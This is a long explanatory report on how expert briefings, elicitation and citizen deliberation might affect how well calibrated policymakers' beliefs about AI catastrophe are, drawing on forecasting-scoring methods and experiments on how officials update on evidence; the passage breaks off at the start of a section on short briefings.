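# How briefings, expert elicitation and citizen deliberation affect the calibration of policymakers' beliefs about AI risk

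## What calibrated belief means and how it is measured

Ministers, legislators and officials have to make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) that depend partly on how likely it is to cause very large harm. The evidence is thin, and people who have studied it closely interpret it differently. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, at the end, a high estimate among the AI experts was still at least a hundred times a low estimate among the experienced forecasters. Policymakers have to form some belief in the meantime, and researchers can study whether outside help improves it if they have a way to tell a good belief from a bad one.

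Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes very large harm. Sources use different thresholds for harm and different time horizons, so an estimate means little without both. Existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, is a far higher threshold.

Policymakers can get help in four main formats. In a short expert briefing, specialists inform an official through a meeting, talk or note that takes a few minutes to a few hours. No one has to state a probability. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' probability estimates. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes one example, a 2022 tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people selected for exceptional records in earlier tournaments) went through four stages in four months.

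The other two formats bring in the public. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced reading, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again to measure how their opinions have changed. In a citizens' assembly, residents chosen by lottery hear evidence, deliberate and agree on recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version of the assembly.

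### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

People are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives the example of checking whether events to which a forecaster gave a probability of about 80% happened about 80% of the time. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of judgements, not of a single one. A general who gives a battle a 70% chance of success and then loses it may have judged badly or been unlucky, as the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman notes in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, and only a run of such judgements can show which.

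The standard check is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. Calibrated judgements fall on the diagonal. To draw one, the analyst usually has to sort the judgements into groups, and when there are only a modest number of judgements, the choice of groups can greatly change the diagram. For one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams from nine, ten and eleven groups. They propose an algorithm that chooses the groups automatically, assuming that the true frequency never falls as the stated probability rises. Because of this sensitivity, thirty or forty answers, about as many as Friedman asked each official for, show little about the shape of one person's curve, so studies of officials pool many people's answers.

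Overconfidence means being more certain of one's judgements than their accuracy justifies. (In everyday speech it also means thinking too highly of one's own abilities, but that sense is not used here.) It can occur with low probabilities as well as high ones. Someone who says 10% about claims that come true 30% of the time is overconfident, because 10% amounts to 90% certainty that the claim is false. Underconfidence is the opposite error. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) cites a study in which analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and the researchers later removed much of the error by making the probabilities more extreme.

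Discrimination is the ability to tell more likely claims from less likely ones, and it differs from calibration. A forecaster who says 55% about every claim that proves true and 45% about every claim that proves false has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. A forecaster who knows only that 60% of the claims on a list are true, and says 60% about each, is perfectly calibrated but no help in judging any particular claim. The national security officials Friedman studied were closer to the first case, since they could rank claims by likelihood but were so overconfident that the error cancelled out most of the benefit of that ability.

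### The Brier score

One number captures both qualities. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns exactly 0.25.

Suppose an official gives 90% to each of ten claims and six of them are true. Each true claim adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Lower scores are better, and the official would have scored 0.24 by saying 60% for every claim, or 0.25 by saying 50%. Ten claims are a small sample, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation for this result. If each claim independently had a 90% chance of being true, six or fewer would be true only about once in eighty tries.

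The score also gives people a reason to report their true beliefs. If an official privately believes *p* but says *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on what the official says, so the expected score is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

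Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name a small value is good. Claims are grouped by stated probability, and the term is the squared gap between each group's probability and the share of its claims that were true, averaged over all the claims. Resolution measures discrimination, so a large value is good. It is calculated the same way, but using the gap between each group's share of true claims and the share in the whole set. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the share of false ones, so it depends only on the questions.

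The table below shows the parts for the same ten claims, six of which are true. In the last two rows, the official splits the claims into five judged more likely, of which four are true, and five judged less likely, of which two are true.

| What the official says | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% to all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
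| 50% to all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 80% to the likelier five, 40% to the rest | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 95% to the likelier five, 10% to the rest | 0.056 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.256 |

The officials in the last two rows are equally knowledgeable, but the one in the last row does worse than someone who answers 50% to every question. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general rule that a forecast is useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term.

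Calibration alone is too easy a test of expertise. Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating* that a forecaster can always make the calibration score as small as desired, even without expertise, and they recommend the Brier score for identifying experts. But Brier scores are comparable only across people who answered the same questions. A score of 0.20 is respectable when about half the claims are true but very poor when only 5% are, because a forecaster who said 5% every time would score 0.0475.

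### Why nobody can score a belief about a one-off catastrophe

Carl Sagan complained that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, which reviews attempts to put numbers on existential hazards, opens with this remark. The arithmetic supports his point even for disasters that people would survive.

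Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 1% and another puts it at 5%. If the century passes without one, the first adviser had given that outcome 99% and the second 95%, so it favours the first by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Starting from even odds, it would take about 73 independent non-events of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1, because 1.042 to the power of 73 is about 20. A catastrophe would favour the second adviser by five to one, but if it were existential, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. A hundred quiet years carry the same weight as one quiet century, because an adviser who says 1% for the century is committed to a 99% chance of getting through all hundred years.

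Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the advisers' records on other questions could not settle this one. In their thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and states it. Another also knows it but never states a probability below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. The two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, one would need on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score. The logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would require about a hundred million.

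Those figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because most of the noise comes from the two forecasters having judged different events. If both judged the same events, much of that noise would cancel, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than any adviser will ever make. A more basic objection also remains, which is that a good record at predicting elections is weak evidence of skill at judging a kind of event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such probabilities, and they worry mainly about inflated ones. But the scoring problem leaves an adviser who says 0.01% as unproven as one who says 10%.

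If people examine forecasts only after disasters, forecasters who always predict disaster will look best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this by simulation. An ideal forecaster made the best possible prediction each time, and an "extremist" added a large constant to it. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecaster. Among the most extreme 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Advisers have reason to know about this incentive, because in 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for failing to warn of the L'Aquila earthquake. The Supreme Court did not acquit the scientists until 2015.

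### What researchers measure instead

Since the belief itself has no score, researchers fall back on four substitutes, each of which tests something a well-founded belief ought to have.

The most direct measure is accuracy on questions that resolve soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such questions are of debatable relevance, while the relevant ones may take decades to resolve. They propose clusters of early indicators, each linked to the long-run outcome and as little as possible to the others. The link to the long-run outcome is the weak point of this approach. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far had no correlation with their long-run risk estimates.

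Karger and colleagues propose adding a faster test called reciprocal scoring, in which teams of forecasters with good track records predict the median answer of another such team and learn within days how close they came. *The forecasting proficiency test* reports that this general type of scoring identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring against real outcomes. That is encouraging for ordinary questions, but forecasters may all lack evidence about AI catastrophe, so a good reciprocal score there could simply reflect skill at guessing what similar people think.

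Coherence can be checked without knowing any outcomes. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 100%. Extinction cannot be likelier than a category of catastrophe that includes it, and the chance of either by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100. Friedman tested officials' coherence by asking half of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such questions, the two halves' average answers summed to 110%. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by presenting the same information differently, and paired wordings are the simplest way to detect one.

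There is decent evidence that people whose beliefs are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability, also tend to be more accurate. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superforecasters*, built a questionnaire on these rules. In three forecasting tournaments, its score predicted accuracy better than any other personal trait they measured. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, found that superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and students on tests of coherence. These tests can identify inconsistent beliefs, but passing one doesn't show that a belief is accurate, because a person can be perfectly coherent whether they put a risk at 0.01% or 50%.

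A well-founded belief should also move by the right amount when evidence arrives. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people that two possibilities were equally likely and then showed them one signal of known accuracy. If the signal is right 55% of the time, the possibility it favors should now be given a 55% chance. People changed their beliefs too much when the accuracy was below 60% and too little when it was above about 67%, and they treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. If the pattern holds for AI risk, a vivid anecdote would move an official too much and a solid body of test results too little. This extrapolates from an abstract laboratory task, although the same pattern appeared in sports betting and stock options, where real money was at stake.

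A related test works even when nobody knows how strong the evidence was. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the fact that when people update by the rules of probability, the movement in their beliefs equals, on average, the fall in their uncertainty. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the person assigns to the event. Suppose an official's estimate of a catastrophe goes from 5% to 20%, back to 5%, up to 20% and back to 5%. The movement is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, but uncertainty began at only 0.0475 and ended where it began. One such record proves little, because an unusual run of news could produce it, but over many people and questions the two totals should agree. Among more than three thousand forecasters of nearly 300 geopolitical events,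 movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%.

The remaining substitute is to measure whether people's confidence matches their knowledge. Researchers ask factual questions and have people rate their confidence in each answer. They then calculate average confidence and how much more confident people are when right than when wrong. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, a 2026 study, used this method and found that people who knew more were more confident and better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. For AI risk, the equivalent would be questions about what current systems can do or what a law requires. If an official is confident but wrong about these, that is a reason to doubt their broader estimate of AI risk.

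### Four things that are not calibration

Much research on informing people about contested science does not measure calibration, though its results are easily mistaken for evidence about it.

Knowledge is the concept closest to calibration. The Covid study suggests that teaching people more may also improve their sense of what they know. But *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) found that, among people who solved reasoning problems with AI, those who knew more about the technology were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. A briefing that raises scores on a quiz about AI may therefore improve calibration, worsen it or leave it unchanged, so calibration has to be measured separately.

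Concern is even less closely related to calibration. In a representative German survey covered by PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, people's estimates of how likely an AI scenario was had little or no correlation with how risky they thought it was. Greater worry after a presentation therefore doesn't show that anyone's probability estimates have changed, let alone improved.

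Agreement can also mislead, since a group can converge on a wrong number. It may still be connected to people's insight into their own reading of the evidence. *Contested science* found that people with poor insight of this kind were four times as likely to polarise over climate change as people with good insight. But this is a correlation between individuals, so it does not show that getting a group to agree gives its members better insight.

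Support for a policy depends on values and on whether the policy would work, as well as on the probability of a catastrophe. Two legislators could therefore both be well calibrated and still disagree about strict rules. One may think a catastrophe has a 1% chance and want the rules because even that risk is too high. The other may put the chance at 20% and vote against them because they think the rules wouldn't work.

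### Participants and recipients

Ministers rarely sit on expert panels or in citizens' assemblies. Friedman remarks that it would be highly unusual for the most senior national security officials to work through the structured techniques that their analysts use every day. Of the four formats, policymakers normally attend only the short briefing. In the other three, they usually receive the output without having taken part, and the researchers measured the participants' beliefs.

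Even if deliberation improves the participants' beliefs, it may not improve those of the policymaker who receives the results. A minister may see months of the panel's argument reduced to one line in a note. Karger and colleagues warn that bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds" because people want to know what the numbers mean, and policymakers want to know what to do now. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions. Their example is Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance of AI doom at 15% and considered that techno-optimism. They would reserve the term for an estimate about a thousand times lower.

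## How officials judge uncertainty and respond to evidence

Friedman's survey is the largest public record of how well national security officials judge uncertainty. Between 2015 and 2023, nineteen cohorts at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States took it as part of their core curriculum. The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most cohorts over 90% took part, so self-selection had little effect on the results.

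Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, producing a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned facts that could be scored immediately, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the judgements were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would reach a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

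When officials gave a claim a 90% chance, it was true about 57% of the time, and when they gave it a 95% chance, it was true 62% of the time. Even when they said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Participants in the Good Judgment Project, a study in which thousands of people forecast world events, did much better. Their 95% forecasts came true about 85% of the time, but they answered different questions. A fairer comparison is with 775 online workers who took the same survey as one cohort at the US National War College. These workers were roughly as overconfident as the officials.

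The average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. About 68% of the officials did worse than 0.25, and 16% did worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

The choice of questions may have made the officials look more overconfident than they are. Hard questions tend to produce overconfidence, while easy ones reduce or reverse it, and people who write quizzes about world affairs are likely to pick surprising facts. Friedman got similar results from virtually any subset of the 250 or so questions, so a few trick questions can't explain the overconfidence, but it could still be inflated if the whole list was hard. The direction of the error is therefore better established than its size. Officials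 also put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and Friedman presents the results only as a measure of intuition. The argument for studying intuition is that first impressions anchor later judgement and senior people often decide without much formal analysis.

### A bias towards believing the claim in the question

Officials were more overconfident when they judged claims likely than when they judged them unlikely. Claims they rated at 90% were true 33 percentage points less often than that. Claims they rated at 10%, which expresses the same degree of certainty, were true 32% of the time, 22 points more often than they estimated. Officials were thus more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones, which Friedman calls a bias towards false positives.

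The paired questions, such as those about Boko Haram and ISIS, suggest that unlucky wording did not produce this pattern. The sum was above 100% for 244 of the 280 pairs, so a handful of odd questions does not explain the 110% total. Friedman suggests that the bias arises because people may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and because they tend to agree with statements put to them. Officials who answered in words such as "likely" instead of percentages showed the same bias.

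Whoever frames a question also shifts the answer. In 2002, US intelligence analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. They concluded that it was, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends dividing the probability among several explanations at once, so that analysts weigh each against the others.

### A two-minute warning

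Before some of the surveys, Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a notice and 643 to go straight to the questions. The notice showed the calibration curve of earlier cohorts and said that they had been overconfident and that almost all of the participants would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

Officials who read the notice had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the control group. The difference is about a quarter of the control group's standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance. About 91% of the improvement came from added caution, as the average distance between an answer and 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23. The officials who read the notice knew no more than the others, and on average they still did worse than someone who always answers 50%.

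Each official took the survey only once, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts even a week. Friedman suggests that some training may only briefly prime people to think in a certain way. If so, the warning would belong in the procedure for each assessment rather than in a yearly course.

Whether such a warning helps also depends on whether people start out overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The analysts answered true-or-false questions about city populations, stating their confidence in each answer, and also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were too narrow, with only about 56% containing the right number, averaged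 over both tests. The same analysts were underconfident on the true-or-false questions, by an average of 12 points.

After the course, the analysts were less confident on both tasks. Their ranges improved, but their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions got worse, and those who improved most on one task were not those who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course taught general caution rather than a better sense of when they were right. The study had no control group, so practice or something else may explain part of the change. Still, the result fits Friedman's finding that nearly all the benefit of the notice came from lower certainty.

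### The Canadian forecasts that were too cautious

Some government forecasters need the opposite advice. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities, taken from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. Subject experts determined what had happened. The forecast was on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Murphy's three-part decomposition of that score gave 0.240 for uncertainty, 0.182 for resolution and only 0.016 for reliability.

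The forecasts erred mainly through underconfidence. On average, they were about eight points less extreme than the analysts' record justified. The gap was larger for difficult questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers, as would be expected if analysts feared being wrong about something important. Mandel and Barnes corrected for this by making the probabilities more extreme. In the version they designed for practical use, 75% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 100%. This cut the average distance from perfect calibration from 12.7 points to 4.6, but they chose the adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on, which overstates the improvement.

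Friedman gives readers nearly the reverse advice. If something seems likely, they should treat the chance as closer to 60% than to 90%, and they should do the same with other people's advice. A minister who hears "90%" would therefore have to lower it if it is a colleague's hunch and raise it if it comes from the Canadian unit. The minister can tell which correction to make only from the source's track record, and Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy.

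Several differences could explain the conflict. The Canadian analysts wrote considered reports on subjects they followed for a living, and their reputations depended on the results, whereas Friedman's officials answered a general quiz in minutes. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, which extended the work to 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that the analysts scored well because their topics were easy, and it again found underconfidence. The original study left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but this is a smaller worry, since the Brier score rose only to 0.090 when Mandel and Barnes included them with partial scores.

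One Canadian unit does not represent all intelligence work. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites a study of 99 US forecasts that were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Overconfidence seems a fair assumption for officials who answer quickly outside their specialism, but not for careful written assessments by specialists, which may be overconfident or underconfident.

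### How far officials move when they see a study

Briefings are meant to change officials' beliefs, so how officials respond to new evidence also matters. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied this with 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, most of them at workshops or at the banks' headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers, meaning programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level staff in government. The others were researchers and staff of aid agencies.

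Participants had to imagine a programme, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled. They spread their probability over possible effects on enrolment, which gave Vivalt and Coville each person's prior, or starting belief, and how sure they were of it. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies and spread their probability again. Chance determined whether the studies were better or worse than the person had expected, and whether they came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. (A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.)

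Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, even though they reported knowing less about the programmes. Their optimism was not clearly a mistake, because their best guesses as a group were spread much like the estimates from 36 studies of cash payments. Vivalt and Coville suggest that policymakers as a group may have been right to expect a broad range of effects, even if each was too sure of their own guess.

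People gave more weight to good news than to bad news. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new studies and 1 means adopting their average, the difference was 0.17 in one comparison. When Vivalt and Coville kept only answers between 0 and 1, it shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. For policymakers, the typical distortion was equivalent to reading a result as half a percentage point better than it was, but this estimate is based on few people and is only borderline significant.

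They also paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, although the evidence for this is weaker still, with only one of three tests giving a significant result. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would affect a typical participant who saw six studies in a row. The participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points when the evidence justified 4.1, an overestimate of about 9%, and the range they were 95% sure contained the effect would be 31% too narrow. Policymakers and researchers started with different beliefs, but neither group was clearly less prone to either bias.

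A small example shows why the interval matters. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, so that they are 95% sure the effect is between about 0 and 4. A study then reports an effect of 6. If the belief and the study's error both follow normal distributions, the official should move a fraction *k* of the way from 2 to 6:

*k* = variance of prior / (variance of prior + variance of study)

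The prior's variance is 1. The first two rows of the table show what the official should believe after a precise study and after a noisy one. In the last row, the official ignores the interval and assumes that any study has a variance of 1.

| Study's 95% interval | Variance used | *k* | New best guess | New 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 7.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.3 to 6.1 |
| 2.1 to 9.9 | 4 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.0 to 4.6 |
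| Ignored | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 |

This official ends up at 4.0 whichever study they read, moving too little after the precise study and too much after the noisy one. Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern with strong and weak signals in the laboratory. Repeated noisy studies make the problem worse. Four that each report 6 should take the official to 4.0, with a range of 2.6 to 5.4. If the official keeps ignoring the intervals, they reach 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 6.1, which is the belief that one precise study would have justified. The justified estimate of 4.0 now lies outside their range, and it will take a lot of evidence to correct their belief.

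Part of the problem may be that people don't understand confidence intervals. In a follow-up by Vivalt and Coville, 877 online workers offered more for a result with a 99% interval than for the same result with a 95% interval, though the two contained the same information. Their offers came somewhat closer to the ideal when they saw sample sizes. Participants in the main experiment still gave intervals some weight. When 308 of them divided real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, wide intervals reduced the share for cash payments by 8.4 percentage points.

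### Brazilian mayors, their beliefs and their policies

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied people with more power than most of those at the bank workshops. Their first experiment measured the beliefs of 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, from 579 Brazilian municipalities. Each official estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. The officials then bid for the result of a real study, using tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. The average bid was worth roughly $36, and most officials received the result regardless of their bid.

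After seeing a result, the officials gave about one-third of the weight to the study and two-thirds to what they had believed before. They gave larger studies more weight, but not nearly enough. A Colombian study had eleven times as many participants as a Jamaican one, so if sample size alone determined precision, its weight relative to the prior should have been eleven times as large. It was only 1.8 times as large. Hjort and colleagues could not say whether the officials updated too much or too little overall, because they had asked for single best guesses and had not measured how sure the officials were. About 28% did not change their estimates and 15% changed them in the wrong direction, though the coarse answer scale accounts for some of this.

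Unlike Vivalt and Coville, they found no sign that officials gave more weight to good news. They estimated the extra weight at 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07, which is hard to reconcile with a bias of 0.17 but consistent with one of 0.08. Officials' preference for good news therefore seems to be small or to depend on the setting. Both projects found that officials neglected precision.

Hjort and colleagues measured policy in the second experiment, which covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors were attending a national convention. They invited about half of the mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session. A presenter explained that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, gave the results of several randomised trials and handed out a printed brief. About 38% of those invited came.

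Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Attendance had raised the share of municipalities using reminder letters by about 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The standard error was 5 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. In the control group, guesses about the letters' effect were about 7 points away from the presenter's main estimate of 12%, and attendance reduced this gap by about a fifth.

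The beliefs did not necessarily cause the policy. The session may have worked by reminding mayors that the letters existed, and Hjort and colleagues accept that simply recommending the letters might have worked as well. Letters are also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, so a belief about them is unusually easy to act on.

The sessions were for mayors, but the beliefs of the tax officials on their finance staff moved at least as far towards the 12% figure as the mayors' own. This is some of the only evidence that the content of a briefing can reach people who were not in the room and last more than a year. However, the content was one simple number, which the mayors could take home in print.

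### Training officials to read evidence

One way to help officials who misread evidence is to teach them to read it. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tried this in Pakistan with new entrants to the senior civil service, whom they call deputy ministers. Some were chosen by lottery to receive a textbook on telling cause from correlation, and the others received a self-help book. Each group watched lectures by its book's author, wrote graded essays and discussed the material in a workshop.

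Months later, the officials chose between funding deworming and school computer labs, then chose again after reading a summary of a randomised trial showing long-run benefits of deworming. Among those with the statistics training, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Only people who had underestimated the benefit switched, as expected if they were responding to the content. In the other group, some moved away from the evidence or overshot it. Trained officials were also willing to spend far more public money on randomised trials and about half as much on correlational data.

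These effects are large, but they show greater responsiveness to evidence, which can occur without better calibration. An official who went from ignoring trials to trusting each one completely would still be poorly calibrated. Mehmood and colleagues did not establish how much one study should have changed officials' views.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested two decision aids as a quicker alternative to a course. The participants were 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When a programme's impact was 1% larger, they valued it only about 0.33% more. The aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of impact into a single figure, raised this by 0.20 percentage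 points. They also made officials more certain of their assessments, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* That may be justified, since the aids made the task easier, but similar aids in a briefing on a disputed risk could make officials more confident without making them more accurate.

Most later trials do not measure the accuracy of beliefs. *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* describes a course for local politicians that ended in January 2025 and raised their statistical literacy. In a British trial, the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025), the two main outcomes were how confident civil service analysts felt about teaching evaluation methods and how many contacts they had in the field. A trial that is still under way, *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?*, will at least test whether policymakers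 find randomised evidence more credible than correlational evidence. Daniel Rogger and Ravi Somani's work in Ethiopia is an exception. They found that giving civil servants an incentive to gather evidence before making decisions significantly reduced the errors in their beliefs, according to Research to Action's *Informing civil servants to make better decisions* (2019).

Training may also be less effective on divisive topics. Mehmood and colleagues see an emerging consensus that policymakers reason towards the conclusions they already favour. The work they cite includes experiments with 954 Danish politicians, reported in *The role of evidence in politics* by Baekgaard et al. Hjort and colleagues found no such tendency among the mayors, but their topic, early childhood programmes, is not very divisive.

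### What carries over to AI risk

Applying these experiments' findings to beliefs about AI catastrophe requires inference, which is safer for some findings than for others. Officials' tendency to be too sure of quick answers probably carries over, since it appeared in every cohort and across many subjects. An official who has read a few articles about AI and feels certain that the danger is imaginary or imminent should heed Friedman's warning.

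Policymakers who heed Friedman's warning about overconfidence should not also apply his numerical correction to AI risk. He advises people to treat an unlikely outcome as closer to 40% than to 10%, which works in a quiz where many unlikely-sounding claims turn out to be true. It would make forecasts much worse for a type of disaster that happens 1% of the time. Saying 1% each time gives an average Brier score of 0.0099, while saying 40% gives 0.162 (lower is better). Being less certain ought to mean moving towards the rate at which such things usually happen, but there is no agreed rate for AI catastrophe. Someone who says 0.1% and someone who says 30% could both accept that they are overconfident and still not know whether to raise or lower their estimates.

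The bias towards false positives raises a similar problem. Asking "What is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050?" can lead people to put the risk higher than asking "What is the chance that the world gets to 2050 without one?", so a briefer should ask both and check whether the answers add up to 100%. But the 110% total came from questions on which the average answer was near the middle of the scale, so a briefer can't use it to work out how much to take off an estimate of 2%.

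The main difficulty with evidence about AI catastrophe is that the formula for *k* requires the study's variance, and there is no impact evaluation from which to get one. An official may instead see an expert survey, a laboratory test of a model or an account of an incident, none of which comes with an interval for the chance of catastrophe. If officials give too little weight to precision when a study reports it, they are unlikely to estimate it correctly themselves. They will probably treat every study as having middling precision, like the official in the worked example.

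Sample size helped people a little in the development studies, but it could mislead them when they read surveys of AI researchers. Children in a trial provide nearly independent information, whereas AI researchers have mostly read the same papers and share the same gaps in knowledge. The average answer of a thousand researchers can therefore be very stable and still be far from the truth. A mayor who trusts larger samples, which is usually sensible, would give such a survey too much weight.

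Statistical training could also mislead officials about AI risk. Those who learn to value randomised trials and discount everything else could conclude that there is no useful evidence about AI catastrophe, and then take the absence of trials as a sign that the risk is low. A course on judging AI risk would have to teach officials how to weigh indirect evidence, which none of the courses in these trials attempted.

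The Brazilian tax experiment suggests that a single short session can move officials' beliefs towards the presenter's number for more than a year. Hjort and colleagues could call this an increase in accuracy because the number summarised several randomised trials. If one group of ministers were told that the chance of AI catastrophe was 10% and another group were told 0.1%, both might be persuaded for just as long, and at least one group would then be badly wrong.

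Narrower questions about AI are much closer to those in these studies. Researchers can run a trial of whether a safeguard makes a model refuse more dangerous requests, and report the result with an interval. It is also possible to score officials' beliefs about what current systems can do, what a law requires or whether a company will release a model by a certain date. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per cohort to run the survey, process the answers and give people individual feedback, and every cohort said that kind of feedback was new to them. A ministry could do the same with thirty statements about AI. It would learn how far to trust its officials' confidence on such matters, but not whether their estimates of the risk of catastrophe were right.

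## Short expert briefings on AI risk

A briefing's effect on an official's calibration depends on choices that someone makes beforehand, often without the official knowing. This is because briefings don't have to follow rules about balance, as deliberative polls do, or about recording estimates, as expert elicitation does.

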